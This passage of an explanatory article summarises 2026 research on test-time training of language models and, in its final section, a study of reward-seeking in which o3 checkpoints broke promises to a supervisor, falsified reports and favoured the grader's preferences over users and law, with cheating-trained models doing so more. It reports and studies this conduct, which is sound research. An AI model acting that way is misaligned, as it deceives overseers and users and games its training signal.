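Developers usually train a model before they release it. In test-time training, the weights also change while the model works on a user's task. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers on this approach and describes it as a middle ground between ordinary training and revising outputs with fixed weights.

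In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one problem at a time. The model wrote 512 solutions in each of 50 steps, and training favored the very best because the researchers needed only one excellent solution. The 25,600 attempts for each problem cost about $500, or 2 cents each. On one programming problem, the best solution ran in 2,198 microseconds on an A100 chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. In a past programming contest, the model's best solution beat the best human score by only 0.01 percent.

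The resulting weights are used only for that problem, so the training is worthwhile only if it produces a better solution than other methods could on the same budget. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that keeping the weights fixed and improving an external memory gave better results on such problems, with about 84 percent less computation.

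Keeping experience in context also worked best when agents had to solve a series of related tasks. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a model 109 tasks in four settings, such as a single database or code project. The agent's score counted only the 16 attempts it made at each task before it could learn from that task.

| What changes between tasks | Average success rate |
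|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Context | 49.4% |
| Context and weights | 51.6% |

The context figures are for the best of four methods for choosing which past attempts to keep, but even the worst method reached 43.5 percent. Adding reinforcement learning raised the average under all four methods by 1 to 6 points.

With past attempts in its context, the agent stopped looking up things it had already found, but it also started skipping checks that each new task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without running a query first. Reinforcement learning restored many of those checks without bringing back the repeated lookups.

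Training in the middle of a task is riskier. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) points out that an agent that gets stuck repeats the same text, and training on that text reinforces behavior that has already failed. Its remedy is to give repeated phrases less weight in training.

### How this differs from human practice

The model needs far more attempts than Ruth, who dropped her remark about the centuries after noticing the problem once. The training round with 1,000 topics used 32,000 openings, which would take her about 16 years of full-time work at an hour each.

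For both people and models, the standard for judging work can come from their own judgment, a teacher or a test. But a person's judgment often improves along with her work, as when a violin teacher helps a student hear errors she used to miss. Pang and colleagues kept the original model as the judge throughout training because a judge that changed with the model could have made the training unstable.

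People forget with time, whereas a saved set of weights works the same a year later. A model forgets when further training changes those weights. Zhai and colleagues also trained a copy of their agent to imitate 200 expert solutions. The copy solved three of the multi-step search questions that the base model had failed, but failed seven that the base model could solve. A developer can go back to the earlier copy of a model, but a person can't return to an earlier state.

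Ruth's practice improves only Ruth, and anyone she teaches still has to practice. If a company updates its main model, every user gets the improvement at once, along with any mistakes the model learned. Mirtaheri and colleagues instead put the changes in a small set of extra weights that served one setting, so other users' copies stayed the same.

### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model can earn reward by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader will approve. If the grader approves only what the developers want, both approaches produce the same outputs and reward, so training can't distinguish between them.

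To measure reward-seeking, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse.

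Each copy then worked on a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

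The late version could look very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believed the grader wanted. This difference also grew in a second test, where the model could falsify a report.

In a broader set of 14 programming tests, the documents described harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks. Later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to any stated preference. The trend was weaker and less certain in some tests, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of work or to models with safety training.

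Højmark and colleagues think this happens because satisfying the grader works on almost every training task. A student who writes for one examiner for years may also learn that examiner's tastes, but she usually has other readers too. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests followed the grader even more. When the documents reversed the grader's preference on one point of style, the share of programs written in that style changed by 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and by 86 points for a version of it trained to cheat.
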